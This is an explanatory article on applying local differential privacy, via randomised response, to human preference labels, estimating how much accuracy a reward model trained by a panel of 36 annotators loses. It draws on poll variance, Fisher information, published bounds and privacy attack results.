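# Local differential privacy on human preference labels: can a few dozen annotators still train a usable reward model?

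## What are preference labels, reward models and local differential privacy?

Developers of AI chatbots tune their systems partly on human judgement. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each pick is a preference label, and a reward model trained on many of these labels learns to score answers roughly as those people would. The labels can be personal, particularly when the prompts touch on politics, religion or health. Local differential privacy protects annotators by having software on their side flip some choices at random before sending them, so that no single recorded choice reveals much about what the person thought.

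The flips also add errors to the data. A very large dataset can tolerate many flips because random errors tend to cancel, but it is less obvious that a small panel's data can. The running example here is a panel of K = 36 annotators who each give m = 1,000 labels, for N = 36,000 labels in all. Published experiments on private preference labels use large public datasets or thousands of users, so the answer for a panel this small has to come from theory, calculation and related experiments.

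### From a choice to a reward model

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual procedure for collecting human preferences, which OpenAI followed for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developer draws a prompt from an existing collection, has a language model write two answers, A and B, and asks an annotator which is better. The annotator's choice is recorded as a single bit, called a preference label.

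A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the answer's score. To fit one, the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

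Training then adjusts the model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). In practice the developer minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over all comparisons. In the example, a label for A has a loss of 0.31 and a label for B has a loss of 1.31. The gradient on the two scores is also about 2.7 times as large for B, the surprising label, as for A, the expected one. This matters for privacy because a deliberately flipped label is often a surprising one.

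Theorists usually work with a simplified reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues take a pre-trained language model, remove its last layer, and keep the rest fixed, so that it turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and only the d weights are learned from the labels. Their proofs concern this linear model, whereas a developer who retrains the whole network has to fit far more weights.

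Reward models are usually judged by reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Even a perfect reward model scores below 100%, because annotators sometimes chothe answer with the lower true score, and no model can predict when. They do so 27% of the time when the two answers' true scores differ by 1.

The developer then uses the reward model to tune a language model, often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the preference labels. Much of the experimental work on privacy uses DPO, so those results apply to reward models only by analogy.

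### What the guarantee limits

The argument for hiding only the annotator's choice depends on how developers assemble preference datasets. Prompts often come from public sources, and a language model writes the answers. In OpenAI's summarisation dataset, for instance, the prompt is a public Reddit post and the annotator picks the better of two summaries. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that the annotator's pick is then the only sensitive element. On a politically charged or ethically delicate prompt, it can expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, which they say could lead to harassment or employment discrimination. A thousand such picks can reveal much more about a person than one. Jiang and colleagues accept that protecting the choice alone is not enough when the prompt is itself private, such as a patient's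 question to a health assistant.

Differential privacy turns "does not reveal much" into an inequality. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D′)

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the record was, so the output carries no information about the record. As ε grows, the output can depend more on the record. Some methods need a small term δ added to the right-hand side, but the method used here does not. In label differential privacy, D and D′ contain the same prompts and answers and differ in only one choice.

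Equivalently, Jiang and colleagues show that seeing the output can multiply or divide an observer's odds that the annotator preferred A by at most e^ε, whatever the observer believed beforehand. For ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so an observer who starts at even odds can end up at most 73% sure. One who was already 80% sure, perhaps from knowing the annotator's politics, can reach 92%. The guarantee limits only how much the output adds to what the observer could already guess.

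Under central privacy, a trusted party holds the true labels and adds noise to whatever it releases. Under local privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the collector never sees the sensitive data and, according to NIST, the US standards institute, does not need to be trusted. Local privacy is stronger, because any procedure that satisfies it also satisfies the central definition with the same ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues note. The definition of differential privacy leaves open whether a "record" is a single answer or everything a person contributed. OpenDP's *The Local Model* calls this choice the "unit of privacy".

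### Randomised response

The simplest way to get local privacy for a yes-or-no choice is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The annotator's software reports the true label with probability p and the opposite label with probability q, where

p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and q = 1 − p

An annotator who prefers A is then p/q = e^ε times as likely to produce a recorded A as one who prefers B. This is the largest ratio the definition permits, so the mechanism adds no more noise than necessary.

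| ε | p (label kept) | q (label flipped) | Expected flips in 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 269 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 18 |

The ln 3 row describes a method a person could carry out with two coins. If the first coin lands heads, they report their true choice. If it lands tails, they flip the second coin to pick A or B. On average, half the reports come from heads and are always correct, and half of the remaining reports match the true choice by chance, so three quarters of all reports are correct.

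With the panel of 36 at ε = 1, about 9,700 of the 36,000 recorded labels are wrong, and nobody can tell which ones. This noise adds to the disagreement already in the labels. In the earlier pair with a reward difference of 1, 73% of true choices favour A. After randomisation at ε = 1, A gets 0.73 × 0.73 from choices kept and 0.27 × 0.27 from choices flipped in its favour, a total of about 61%. A's share is still above an even split, but by 11 points instead of 23.

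Anything computed from a private output keeps the same privacy guarantee. Once the labels have gone through randomised response, the developer can fit several reward models, make ten passes over the data, tune a chatbot with them and publish everything without changing ε, provided nobody learns which labels were randomly flipped. Methods that add noise during training are more restrictive. Jiang and colleagues point out that their method draws fresh noise each time it processes an example, so every additional pass uses the privacy budget again.

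The second rule is that budgets add up. Two private releases about the same data, with budgets ε₁ and ε₂, together satisfy a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose a developer puts the same comparison to the same annotator twice, with a fresh random flip at ε = 1 each time, and records A twice. An observer who began at even odds now has odds of e², about 7.4 to 1, that the true answer is A, and is 88% sure of it. Asking different questions does not weaken the protection of any single answer in this way, but the budgets still add up when the goal is to protect all of a person's answers together. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) state the rule for survey respondents in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*: n answers at ε each have a total budget of n × ε. For an annotator with 1,000 labels at ε = 1, the total is 1,000, which gives practically no protection.

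### Do trained models reveal the choices?

A collector who holds unprotected labels can read them, so no experiment is needed to justify local privacy when annotators distrust the collector. An outsider who has only the trained model may or may not be able to recover the annotators' choices. This has to be tested, and a weaker form of privacy would also help against that outsider.

The most direct test comes from Jiang and colleagues, who built it to check PrivDPO, their private variant of DPO. The attacker knows a prompt and its two answers and tries to work out which one the annotator chose. For each answer, the attacker measures how much more probable it became after tuning, and guesses the one with the larger gain. A correct guess is weak evidence of memorisation, because anyone can often guess the better answer from the text. To look for memorisation, the researchers therefore measured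 the improvement over the original model's guesses on comparisons used in training, and subtracted the improvement on comparisons held out from training.

For ordinary DPO, the remainder was 9.8 percentage points on a dialogue dataset, 7.4 on summarisation and 9.6 on a general instruction-following dataset. For PrivDPO, randomised response and two other private methods, it was below 0.9 points on all three datasets at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 it ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 points and was highest for randomised response. The results for ordinary DPO are strong evidence of a leak. The near-zero figures for the private methods are weaker evidence of protection, because a better attack might extract more, and the researchers call the test a sanity check that gives a lower bound. The protection comes from the inequality, which holds against any attacker.

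The collector can infer much more about a label than an outsider can. At ε = 0.5, a collector who sees a randomised label and starts from even odds guesses the true choice correctly 62% of the time, 12 points better than chance. In this test, the attacker with only the finished model gained less than one point from memorisation, presumably because training combines each label with tens of thousands of others.

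In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker can tell if a given comparison was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack. They scored the attack by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training comparison above one from outside, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open language model, tuned on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the attack scored 0.93 after DPO and only 0.52 after PPO. On an easier task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, the attack after DPO scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the larger models and 0.69 to 0.77 on the small GPT-2 models.

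The gap between DPO and PPO is only partly good news for anyone who trains a reward model. Feng and colleagues explain that DPO fits the language model directly to the labels, whereas PPO uses them only through the reward model. But the developer also fits the reward model directly to the labels, with a loss of the same form as DPO's, and the attacks targeted only the tuned language models. The 0.52 is therefore little reassurance to a developer who publishes the reward model itself. The theoretical results are also unfavourable to small collections, because under some simplifying assumptions the lower bound on the attack's score rises as the number of training comparisons falls.

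The Stack Exchange preferences come from vote counts and the film-review preferences from sentiment, so neither dataset contains the kind of private opinion that matters here. Qi and colleagues used more sensitive data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about topics such as religion, gender roles and politics. They tuned a language model on the averaged answers of different regions, then simulated an attacker who has full access to the model's parameters and tries to work out which region a given record came from. They plot hits against false alarms and describe the probability of telling the regions apart as high. The attack recovers information about a group whose answers they had already averaged, and they leave attacks on individual respondents to future work.

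## How inaccurate does a randomised poll become when few people answer?

A poll on a single question is the simplest case for measuring how much randomised response reduces accuracy. Suppose a developer shows one pair of answers, A and B, to n people, and each person gives one preference label. The developer wants to know π, the share of the population that prefers A. Because each person answers only once, protecting the answer is the same as protecting the person.

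### Correcting for the flips

Random flips pull the recorded result towards 50%, as when a 73% share for A became 61% at ε = 1. In general,

expected reported share = πp + (1 − π)q = q + π(p − q)

The developer knows p and q, so the pull is easy to undo. Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), gave the estimate that follows from solving for π:

estimate of π = (reported share − q)/(p − q)

In *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016) derive the same formula by maximum likelihood and show that it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true share over many repetitions of the poll.

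A single poll can still be far off. Suppose 20 of 36 recorded labels favour A at ε = 1. The reported share is 55.6%, and the corrected estimate is 62%. One more label for A would have raised the estimate to 68%. Each label shifts the estimate by 6.0 points, compared with 2.8 points in an ordinary poll of 36, because the correction divides by p − q = 0.46, which magnifies chance fluctuations along with the signal.

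With few people and a small ε, the formula can return impossible values. At ε = 0.5, 24 labels for A out of 36 give an estimate of 118%. In *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) move such an estimate to the nearest possible value, here 100%. This always brings the estimate closer to the truth but introduces a small bias.

### The standard error

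Each recorded label favours A with probability λ = q + π(p − q), so the reported share has variance λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing by p − q divides the variance by (p − q)², which gives

variance of the estimate = λ(1 − λ)/[n(p − q)²] = [π(1 − π) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²]/n

The term π(1 − π) is the sampling error that any poll has because n people stand in for a larger population. It is never more than 0.25. The second term comes from the random flips and does not depend on what people think. The second term is 0.92 at ε = 1, so the flips add at least three and a half times as much variance as sampling, and it rises to 3.9 at ε = 0.5.

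The standard error is the square root of the variance. In percentage points, for a true share of 50%, it comes to:

| People (n) | No privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = ln 3 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 34.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 2.08 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 6.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.04 |
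| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.204 |

In the two-coin method (ε = ln 3), random flipping adds 0.75/n to the variance. At an even split, the total variance is (0.25 + 0.75)/n = 1/n, so the standard error is 1/√n, twice that of an ordinary poll.

Within each column, privacy multiplies the error by a constant factor. At ε = 1, the error is about 2.2 times the ordinary one, whether 36 people answer or a million. This increase hardly matters with a million people, where the error rises from 0.05 to 0.11 points, but it makes an already rough poll of 36 people nearly useless. In the example above, a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors turns the estimate of 62% into a range from 27% to 97%.

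Holohan and colleagues caution that the 1.96 rule relies on a normal approximation, which is guaranteed to hold only as n grows. Their alternative, Chebyshev's inequality, avoids the approximation but widens the margin to 4.5 standard errors, or 81 points in either direction. That margin is too pessimistic here because, with 36 labels and a reported share near one half, the normal approximation is already close to the exact binomial calculation.

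Strong agreement among respondents reduces the error less in a randomised poll than in an ordinary one. Without privacy, the standard error for 36 people falls from 8.3 percentage points at an even split to 5.0 when 90% prefer A. At ε = 1 it falls only from 18.0 to 16.8, because randomisation flips answers just as often when people agree.

Another way to read the table is as a loss of people. At an even split, n randomised answers are as informative as n × (p − q)² true ones. The 36 people are then worth about 21 at ε = 2, 8 at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 0.5. To match an ordinary poll of 36, a developer would need 169 people at ε = 1 and 600 at ε = 0.5. (Whether the same discount applies to a reward model, which pools labels from many different comparisons, is a separate matter.)

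At ε = 0.5, the poll of 36 is often less accurate than ignoring the data and guessing 50%. That guess has a smaller typical error than Warner's estimate whenever the true share is between about 17% and 83%. At ε = 1, the guess has the smaller error between about 32% and 68%, a range that covers many of the comparisons on which people disagree.

The comparison with an ordinary poll assumes that people answer an ordinary poll truthfully. Warner designed randomised response because people asked about something embarrassing may refuse to answer or lie, and randomisation might persuade them to be honest. By the variance formula, at ε = 1 and with 36 people, randomised response is more accurate than direct questioning only if evasion would shift the direct result by more than about 16 points. With 1,000 people, a shift of 3 points is enough. Researchers disagree about whether the method makes people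 more honest. Holohan and colleagues list studies in which it outperformed other survey techniques and others that cast doubt on it, and note that public trust in it is low.

### How often does the poll pick the wrong winner?

A developer may only want to know which answer most people prefer. This is easier than estimating the exact share, and Warner's correction doesn't change which answer comes out ahead. Both answers are equally likely to be flipped, so the corrected estimate is above 50% exactly when the raw tally is.

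Suppose 60% of the population prefers A and the developer polls 36 people drawn from it. Without privacy, B wins 8% of such polls because of chance in who was asked. With randomised answers, B wins 14% of polls at ε = 2, 23% at ε = 1 and 32% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, another 11% of polls are ties, and only 65% identify the more popular answer.

If the developer cares only about these 36 people, the poll has no sampling error and is a little more reliable. If 22 of the 36 prefer A, the flips alone put B ahead about 19% of the time at ε = 1.

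The chance of a reversal falls quickly as more people answer. With the same 60–40 split at ε = 1, it is about 15% for 100 people and 0.15% for 1,000.

### What would a trusted party gain?

In a poll, central privacy adds noise only once, to the total count. One person can change the count of A votes by at most 1, so the standard method, given in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011), is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, that number has a standard deviation of 1.4 votes, whether 36 people voted or a million.

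With local privacy, every person adds noise. Their independent errors partly cancel, so the total noise grows as √n rather than n. At ε = 1, the noise in the corrected count has a standard deviation of 5.8 votes for 36 people, 96 for 10,000 and 960 for a million. As a share of n, local noise shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than central noise, which shrinks as 1/n.

If the 36 respondents trust someone with their true answers, the poll's total standard error at ε = 1 falls from 18.0 points to 9.2, slightly above the 8.3 points of a poll with no privacy. At ε = 0.5, it falls from 34.0 points to 11.5.

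Central privacy's relative advantage over local privacy is smallest for small groups. At ε = 1, the local noise is 4 times the central noise for 36 people and about 680 times for a million. The larger ratio does little harm with a million people, because both kinds of noise are tiny fractions of the total.

### Why can no local method do better?

Duchi and colleagues proved that no way of randomising answers, Warner's or any other, avoids the √n growth if each person's message satisfies ε-local privacy.

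The argument treats estimation as a test. Imagine two towns, one where 50% of people prefer A and one where 60% do. A pollster who can estimate shares accurately can tell which town a set of answers came from. Privacy makes the towns harder to tell apart, because randomised response at ε = 1 shrinks the 10-point gap in true answers to a 4.6-point gap in recorded ones.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the evidence in one answer as the average log of the odds it gives in favour of the right town. This evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts it to about a quarter. Here each answer's evidence drops from 0.020 to 0.0043. Evidence from separate people adds up, so the total from n people is proportional to n × (gap)² × (p − q)². Telling the towns apart takes a certain amount of evidence, so the smallest detectable gap shrinks as 1/√n, with a multiplier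 that grows as ε falls.

Duchi and colleagues show that every locally private method loses information in the same way. Each person's message, whatever its form, carries evidence of at most a constant times (e^ε − 1)² times the square of the gap. For small ε, this reduces the effective number of people from n to order ε²n. Randomised response achieves that order, so it is optimal up to a constant.

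Constant factors matter a great deal with 36 people, and this bound's constant is weak. Its explicit form, which holds for ε up to about 0.63, caps the effective number at 4ε²n. At ε = 0.5 the cap equals n, which is no restriction, while randomised response gives about 0.06n. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a method up to 16 times as efficient.

For yes-or-no questions, Holohan and colleagues consider every scheme with two possible reports, including those that flip A more often than B. The variance falls as either answer becomes more likely to be reported unchanged, so the best scheme raises both probabilities as far as privacy allows, which makes both equal to p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This holds for any true share strictly between 0 and 1.

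Messages richer than a single bit do not help either. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), a paper on marking AI-generated text, credits Kairouz and colleagues with showing in 2014 that randomised response is the most informative ε-private choice for binary data. A short argument shows why. Suppose a rival method sends message y with probability P_A(y) if the person prefers A and P_B(y) if the person prefers B. A collector who has only a randomised-response report can imitate it. On seeing "A", the collector draws y with probability

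[e^ε P_A(y) − P_B(y)]/(e^ε − 1)

and on seeing "B" uses the same formula with A and B swapped. The privacy inequality guarantees that these probabilities are never negative. Averaged over the random flips, they reproduce P_A and P_B exactly. Anything the rival's data can show, the randomised-response data can therefore show too, and the errors in the table are the price of ε-local privacy itself. A developer can lower them only by recruiting more people, raising ε, bringing in outside knowledge about the likely answer, or changing who has to be trusted.

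### How large are real deployments?

Companies that use local privacy have mostly chosen to collect data from more people. Google built a system called RAPPOR into its Chrome browser to learn, for example, which homepages malicious software was setting. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) reports daily data from about 14 million Chrome users who had opted in. Even so, a homepage had to appear on about 14,000 of those browsers before the analysis could detect it.

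Their calculations for ε = ln 3 follow the √n rule, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency requires a hundred times as many reports. Detecting an item that 1% of people have takes one million reports, an item at 0.1% takes 100 million, and one at 0.01% takes 10 billion. In a simulation of recovering the shape of a bell curve, they found 10,000 reports "just too noisy". The curve began to emerge at 100,000 reports and was clear at a million.

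Those tasks are harder than a vote between two answers, because RAPPOR has to pick rare items out of a long list and spreads each person's value over many noisy bits. A 60–40 majority can be detected with far fewer people, as the reversal rates show. Erlingsson and colleagues did recover ten common program names from a smaller collection of 186,792 reports, sent by 10,133 Windows computers at ε of about 1.07. Each name made up roughly 2.5% to 4.5% of reports, and one was a malicious program they were looking for. They had hoped to detect anything above 1.5%.

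Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017) describes a deployment on hundreds of millions of devices, covering popular emojis, new words and websites that drain the battery. Its privacy budgets are looser than most in the table: ε = 2 for health data types, 4 for emojis and 8 for websites where people want video to play automatically. Each budget covers one event, such as typing an emoji, and a device may report several events. With 100 million records at ε = 2, the noise in a count is roughly 10,000 by the paper's formula, or about 0.01% of the total. Apple drops any item whose estimated count is below a set threshold.

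In 2025 Apple described a similar poll for Genmoji, its feature for generating custom emojis from a typed description. Apple asks randomly chosen devices, from users who have opted in, whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and some of the replies are random. The company sets the noise so that "hundreds of people" must use the same term before it can be discovered. Apple doesn't give ε or the number of devices, so outsiders can't calculate the poll's accuracy. But the threshold is several times the size of a 36-person panel, so a term used by all 36 members and nobody else would stay hidden.

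## Does a reward model lose accuracy in the same way as a poll?

The poll used 36 randomised answers to estimate a single number. The same panel's reward model uses 36,000 randomised answers to fit one shared set of weights. Each label loses information to the random flips just as it would in a poll, but the errors can cancel over a thousand times as many labels. How much this helps depends on the number of weights.

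Under a per-label guarantee, each answer an annotator gives has its own privacy budget of ε. The error formulas then contain the number of labels, N, but not the number of annotators, K. They also treat annotators as interchangeable, although real annotators disagree with one another.

### Pooling different comparisons

A reward model can learn even if annotators label each comparison only once. Suppose a model has one feature, whether an answer cites a source, and one weight, θ, the reward for citing one. Each comparison pairs an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't. The prompts all differ, but every label helps estimate θ. If people are nearly indifferent to sources, 36 randomised labels at ε = 1 give a standard error of 0.72 for θ, and 36,000 labels reduce it to 0.023.

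With d features, the labels have to determine d weights. For close comparisons and large N, the standard approximation for maximum likelihood gives

typical error in a predicted reward difference ≈ 2√(d/N)/(p − q)

The typical error here is the root mean square over new comparisons from the same source as the training data. Near an even split, a reward difference of 0.1 shifts the predicted share of votes by 2.5 points, so dividing by four turns the error into a share. For N = 36,000, the error in percentage points is:

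| Weights (d) | Labels per weight | No privacy | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,200 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 360 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 18.0 | 34.0 |

The bottom row has the same errors as the poll of 36 people because 36,000 labels divided among 1,000 weights leave 36 for each. In this approximation, a reward model with d weights trained on N labels is as accurate as a poll of N/d people. As in the poll, privacy at ε = 1 multiplies the error by 2.2 in every row. That increase matters little with five features but a great deal with a thousand, and the last layer of a language model usually has a thousand or more.

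The bottom row probably overstates how well plain maximum likelihood performs, because the method does worse than the approximation predicts when there are few labels per weight. Developers can offset some of this shortfall by penalising large weights, which helps most when only a few features matter.

### How many true labels is a randomised label worth?

Dividing the error by p − q has the same effect as multiplying N by (p − q)², which is also the factor for an evenly split poll. Fisher information explains this reduction in effective sample size and why it is larger for some comparisons than for others.

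Fisher information measures how precisely a piece of data can pin down an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the reward difference between two answers, and π is the probability that an annotator prefers A. If the reward difference rises slightly, π rises at the rate π(1 − π), which is the slope of the sigmoid. The information in a label is the square of that rate divided by the label's variance. A true label also has variance π(1 − π), so

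information in a true label = [π(1 − π)]²/[π(1 − π)] = π(1 − π)

A randomised label favours A with probability λ = q + π(p − q). This probability changes only p − q times as fast as π does, and the label's variance is λ(1 − λ), so

information in a randomised label = (p − q)²[π(1 − π)]²/[λ(1 − λ)]

The ratio of the two is the fraction of information that survives:

fraction retained = (p − q)²π(1 − π)/[λ(1 − λ)] = π(1 − π)/[π(1 − π) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²]

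The last expression contains the two terms from the poll's variance, one for ordinary sampling error and one for the noise from random flips. Information from independent labels adds up, so the effective number of labels is the actual number times the fraction of information retained.

| Split of true preferences | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
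| 73–27 (reward difference 1) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 90–10 (reward difference 2.2) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 95–5 (reward difference 3) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

For an even split, λ is also one half and the fraction is exactly (p − q)². If all of the panel's 36,000 comparisons are close, they are worth about 2,200 true labels at ε = 0.5, 7,700 at ε = 1, 20,900 at ε = 2 and 33,500 at ε = 4.

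Clear-cut comparisons lose more information. At ε = 1, a 90–10 comparison keeps 9% of its information, so 36,000 of them would carry about as much as 3,200 true labels. Without privacy, a vote for the unpopular answer is rare and therefore informative. After randomisation, the unpopular answer makes up 32% of recorded labels instead of 10%, and more than three quarters of those labels were randomly flipped from the popular answer.

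A real dataset mixes easy and hard comparisons. If half of the 36,000 comparisons were 50–50 and half 90–10, with similar differences in their features, the dataset would keep 18% of its information at ε = 1 and be worth about 6,500 true labels. Most of the remaining information would come from the 50–50 pairs. A true label on a 50–50 pair carries 2.8 times as much information about the reward difference as one on a 90–10 pair, and randomisation at ε = 1 raises that ratio to 6.7. Randomisation therefore gives a developer who can choose which pairs to send to annotators more reason to choose close ones. But the ratio overstates the benefit, because answers that people find easy to tell apart usually differ more in their features, and larger differences make a label more informative about the reward model's weights.

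The imitation argument for the poll also applies here, so no other method with the same ε would retain more information. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) restates the general result behind this argument, that randomly transforming data never increases its Fisher information.

### What has been proved for a linear reward model?

The Fisher calculation is an approximation for large N. It guarantees nothing about a particular dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues prove bounds that do, for a linear reward model whose labels have gone through randomised response. Leaving out a small term for regularisation, their result is that with probability at least 1 − α,

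error ≤ (C/γ) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √[(d + log(1/α))/N]

The left side is again the typical error in a predicted reward difference, measured on the comparisons in the dataset. C is an unspecified constant, α is the chance that the bound fails, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be. The middle factor is 1/(p − q), so privacy affects the bound in the same way as it affects the approximation.

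That factor also equals 1 + 2/(e^ε − 1), which separates the ordinary error from the error that privacy adds. Up to constants, the ordinary error is √(d/N) and the added error is √(d/N)/(e^ε − 1). For small ε, the added error is roughly √(d/N)/ε, so halving ε doubles it. For large ε, it shrinks exponentially as ε increases.

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Once N is large enough, every method with ε-local label privacy has an expected squared error of at least a constant times

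d/N + d/[(e^ε − 1)²N]

in the worst case. The proof replaces the two towns of the polling argument with a large collection of possible weight vectors, and shows that private labels carry too little evidence to tell them apart.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. They study how far the trained model's average loss exceeds the lowest that any weights could achieve. For two-way labels and large N, the unavoidable excess is of order 1/√N times the larger of 1 and √[2e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²]. Apart from the 2, the expression under the root is the flip-noise term from the poll. The terms match because their hardest case is a poll, with a loss that ignores the prompts and answers and depends only on how often each label occurs. A training method that beat the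 bound on every dataset could therefore be used to run polls more accurately than local privacy allows.

### What do the bounds assume?

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the features and weights are bounded. No answer's feature vector is longer than L and the weight vector is no longer than B, so no reward difference exceeds R = 2LB. The number γ is the slope of the sigmoid at that largest difference, which makes

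1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

This multiplier is about 5 when R = 1, 22 when R = 3 and 150 when R = 5. It grows because large reward differences are hard to measure from choices. A difference of 3 produces a 95% preference and a difference of 4.6 produces a 99% preference, and it takes many labels to tell those apart.

Much of the multiplier comes from worst-case reasoning, since the proof treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the most extreme one. The lower bound has no such factor, so the two bounds agree closely only when R is small. For a panel of 36, the upper bound is too loose to predict the error. With R = 5, d = 1,000 and ε = 1, it limits the error to about 54 × C in a model whose reward differences never exceed 5. The theorem does establish how the error changes with N, d and ε.

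The comparisons must also vary along every feature whose weight the developer wants to learn. If no comparison pairs a polite answer with a rude one, no number of labels will reveal the weight on politeness. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves a version of this. When the comparisons don't vary along a needed direction, two different reward functions predict exactly the same labels, and no method can choose the best answers under both, however large N is.

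The bound on predicted reward differences avoids this problem by measuring error only on comparisons like those in the dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights themselves grows as 1/κ, where κ is the smallest amount of variation in any direction and must be above zero. Even when the variation is spread as evenly as possible, κ shrinks as 1/d, and this bound is √d times larger than the one for predicted differences.

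Coverage affects how the panel should divide its work. If all 36 annotators label the same 1,000 pairs, the developer still has 36,000 labels but only 1,000 distinct comparisons, which can determine at most 1,000 weights. Giving every annotator different pairs removes that limit, but the developer can then no longer see where annotators disagree.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data. They drew the features and true weights from a bell curve, used 3, 5 or 10 features, and generated between 1,000 and 10,000 labels, repeating each sample size 100 times. They compared a non-private method with local and central private methods at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In the plotted results for five features, every method's error fell as the number of labels grew. The non-private method had the smallest error and the local method the largest, as the theory predicts.

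The paper calls its simulations a proof of concept, and the local method faced a very hard task at the smallest ε. At ε = 0.1, (p − q)² is 0.0025, so 10,000 labels are equivalent to at most 25 labels without privacy noise, and 1,000 labels to at most 2.5, with five unknown weights to estimate. The real figures are lower still, because features and weights drawn this way typically give reward differences of around 3, which makes most comparisons clear-cut. The experiment supports the ranking of the methods but provides little evidence about a language model's reward model, which has far more features and is trained on labels from real annotators.

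### Would a trusted party help as much as in a poll?

As in the poll, a trusted party needs to add noise only once. Chowdhury and colleagues' central method trains on the true labels but adds one random term to the training loss, which shifts the fitted weights in a random direction. The method needs the small allowance δ in the privacy definition. The accuracy lost to privacy is then of order 1/(εN), compared with 1/[(e^ε − 1)√N] for local privacy. With 36,000 labels at ε = 1, the second expression is 110 times the first.

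This advantage shrinks as the number of features, d, grows, because the upper bound for the central method contains a factor of √[d log(1/δ)] that the local bound lacks. With δ = 0.00001 and constants ignored, the ratio falls from 110 to about 15 for five features and to about 1 for a thousand. These are ratios of upper bounds, so the true advantage may be larger. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for central privacy differ by a factor of order d, and they leave that gap as an open problem. The theory therefore does not establish how much a trusted party would help a panel of 36 whose reward model has a thousand features.

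Chen and Tan study a less demanding goal under central privacy: choosing the best answer to each prompt from a fixed list. They measure the average reward lost by choosing wrongly. Without privacy, this loss falls exponentially as N grows, at a rate that depends on how close the best answers are to their rivals. The chance that the poll would pick the wrong winner fell in a similar way. Chen and Tan show that central label privacy leaves the order of the exponential rate unchanged once the dataset is large enough, and they describe privacy in that case as coming "for free". Local privacy never reaches that point, because randomised response removes the same fraction of each label's information whatever the size of the dataset.

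### From the reward model to the chatbot

Theorists call a chatbot tuned with the reward model a policy. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) show that, for linear models, the analysis of both reward-model training and DPO reduces to estimating the weights of a logistic regression, the problem Chowdhury and colleagues had studied.

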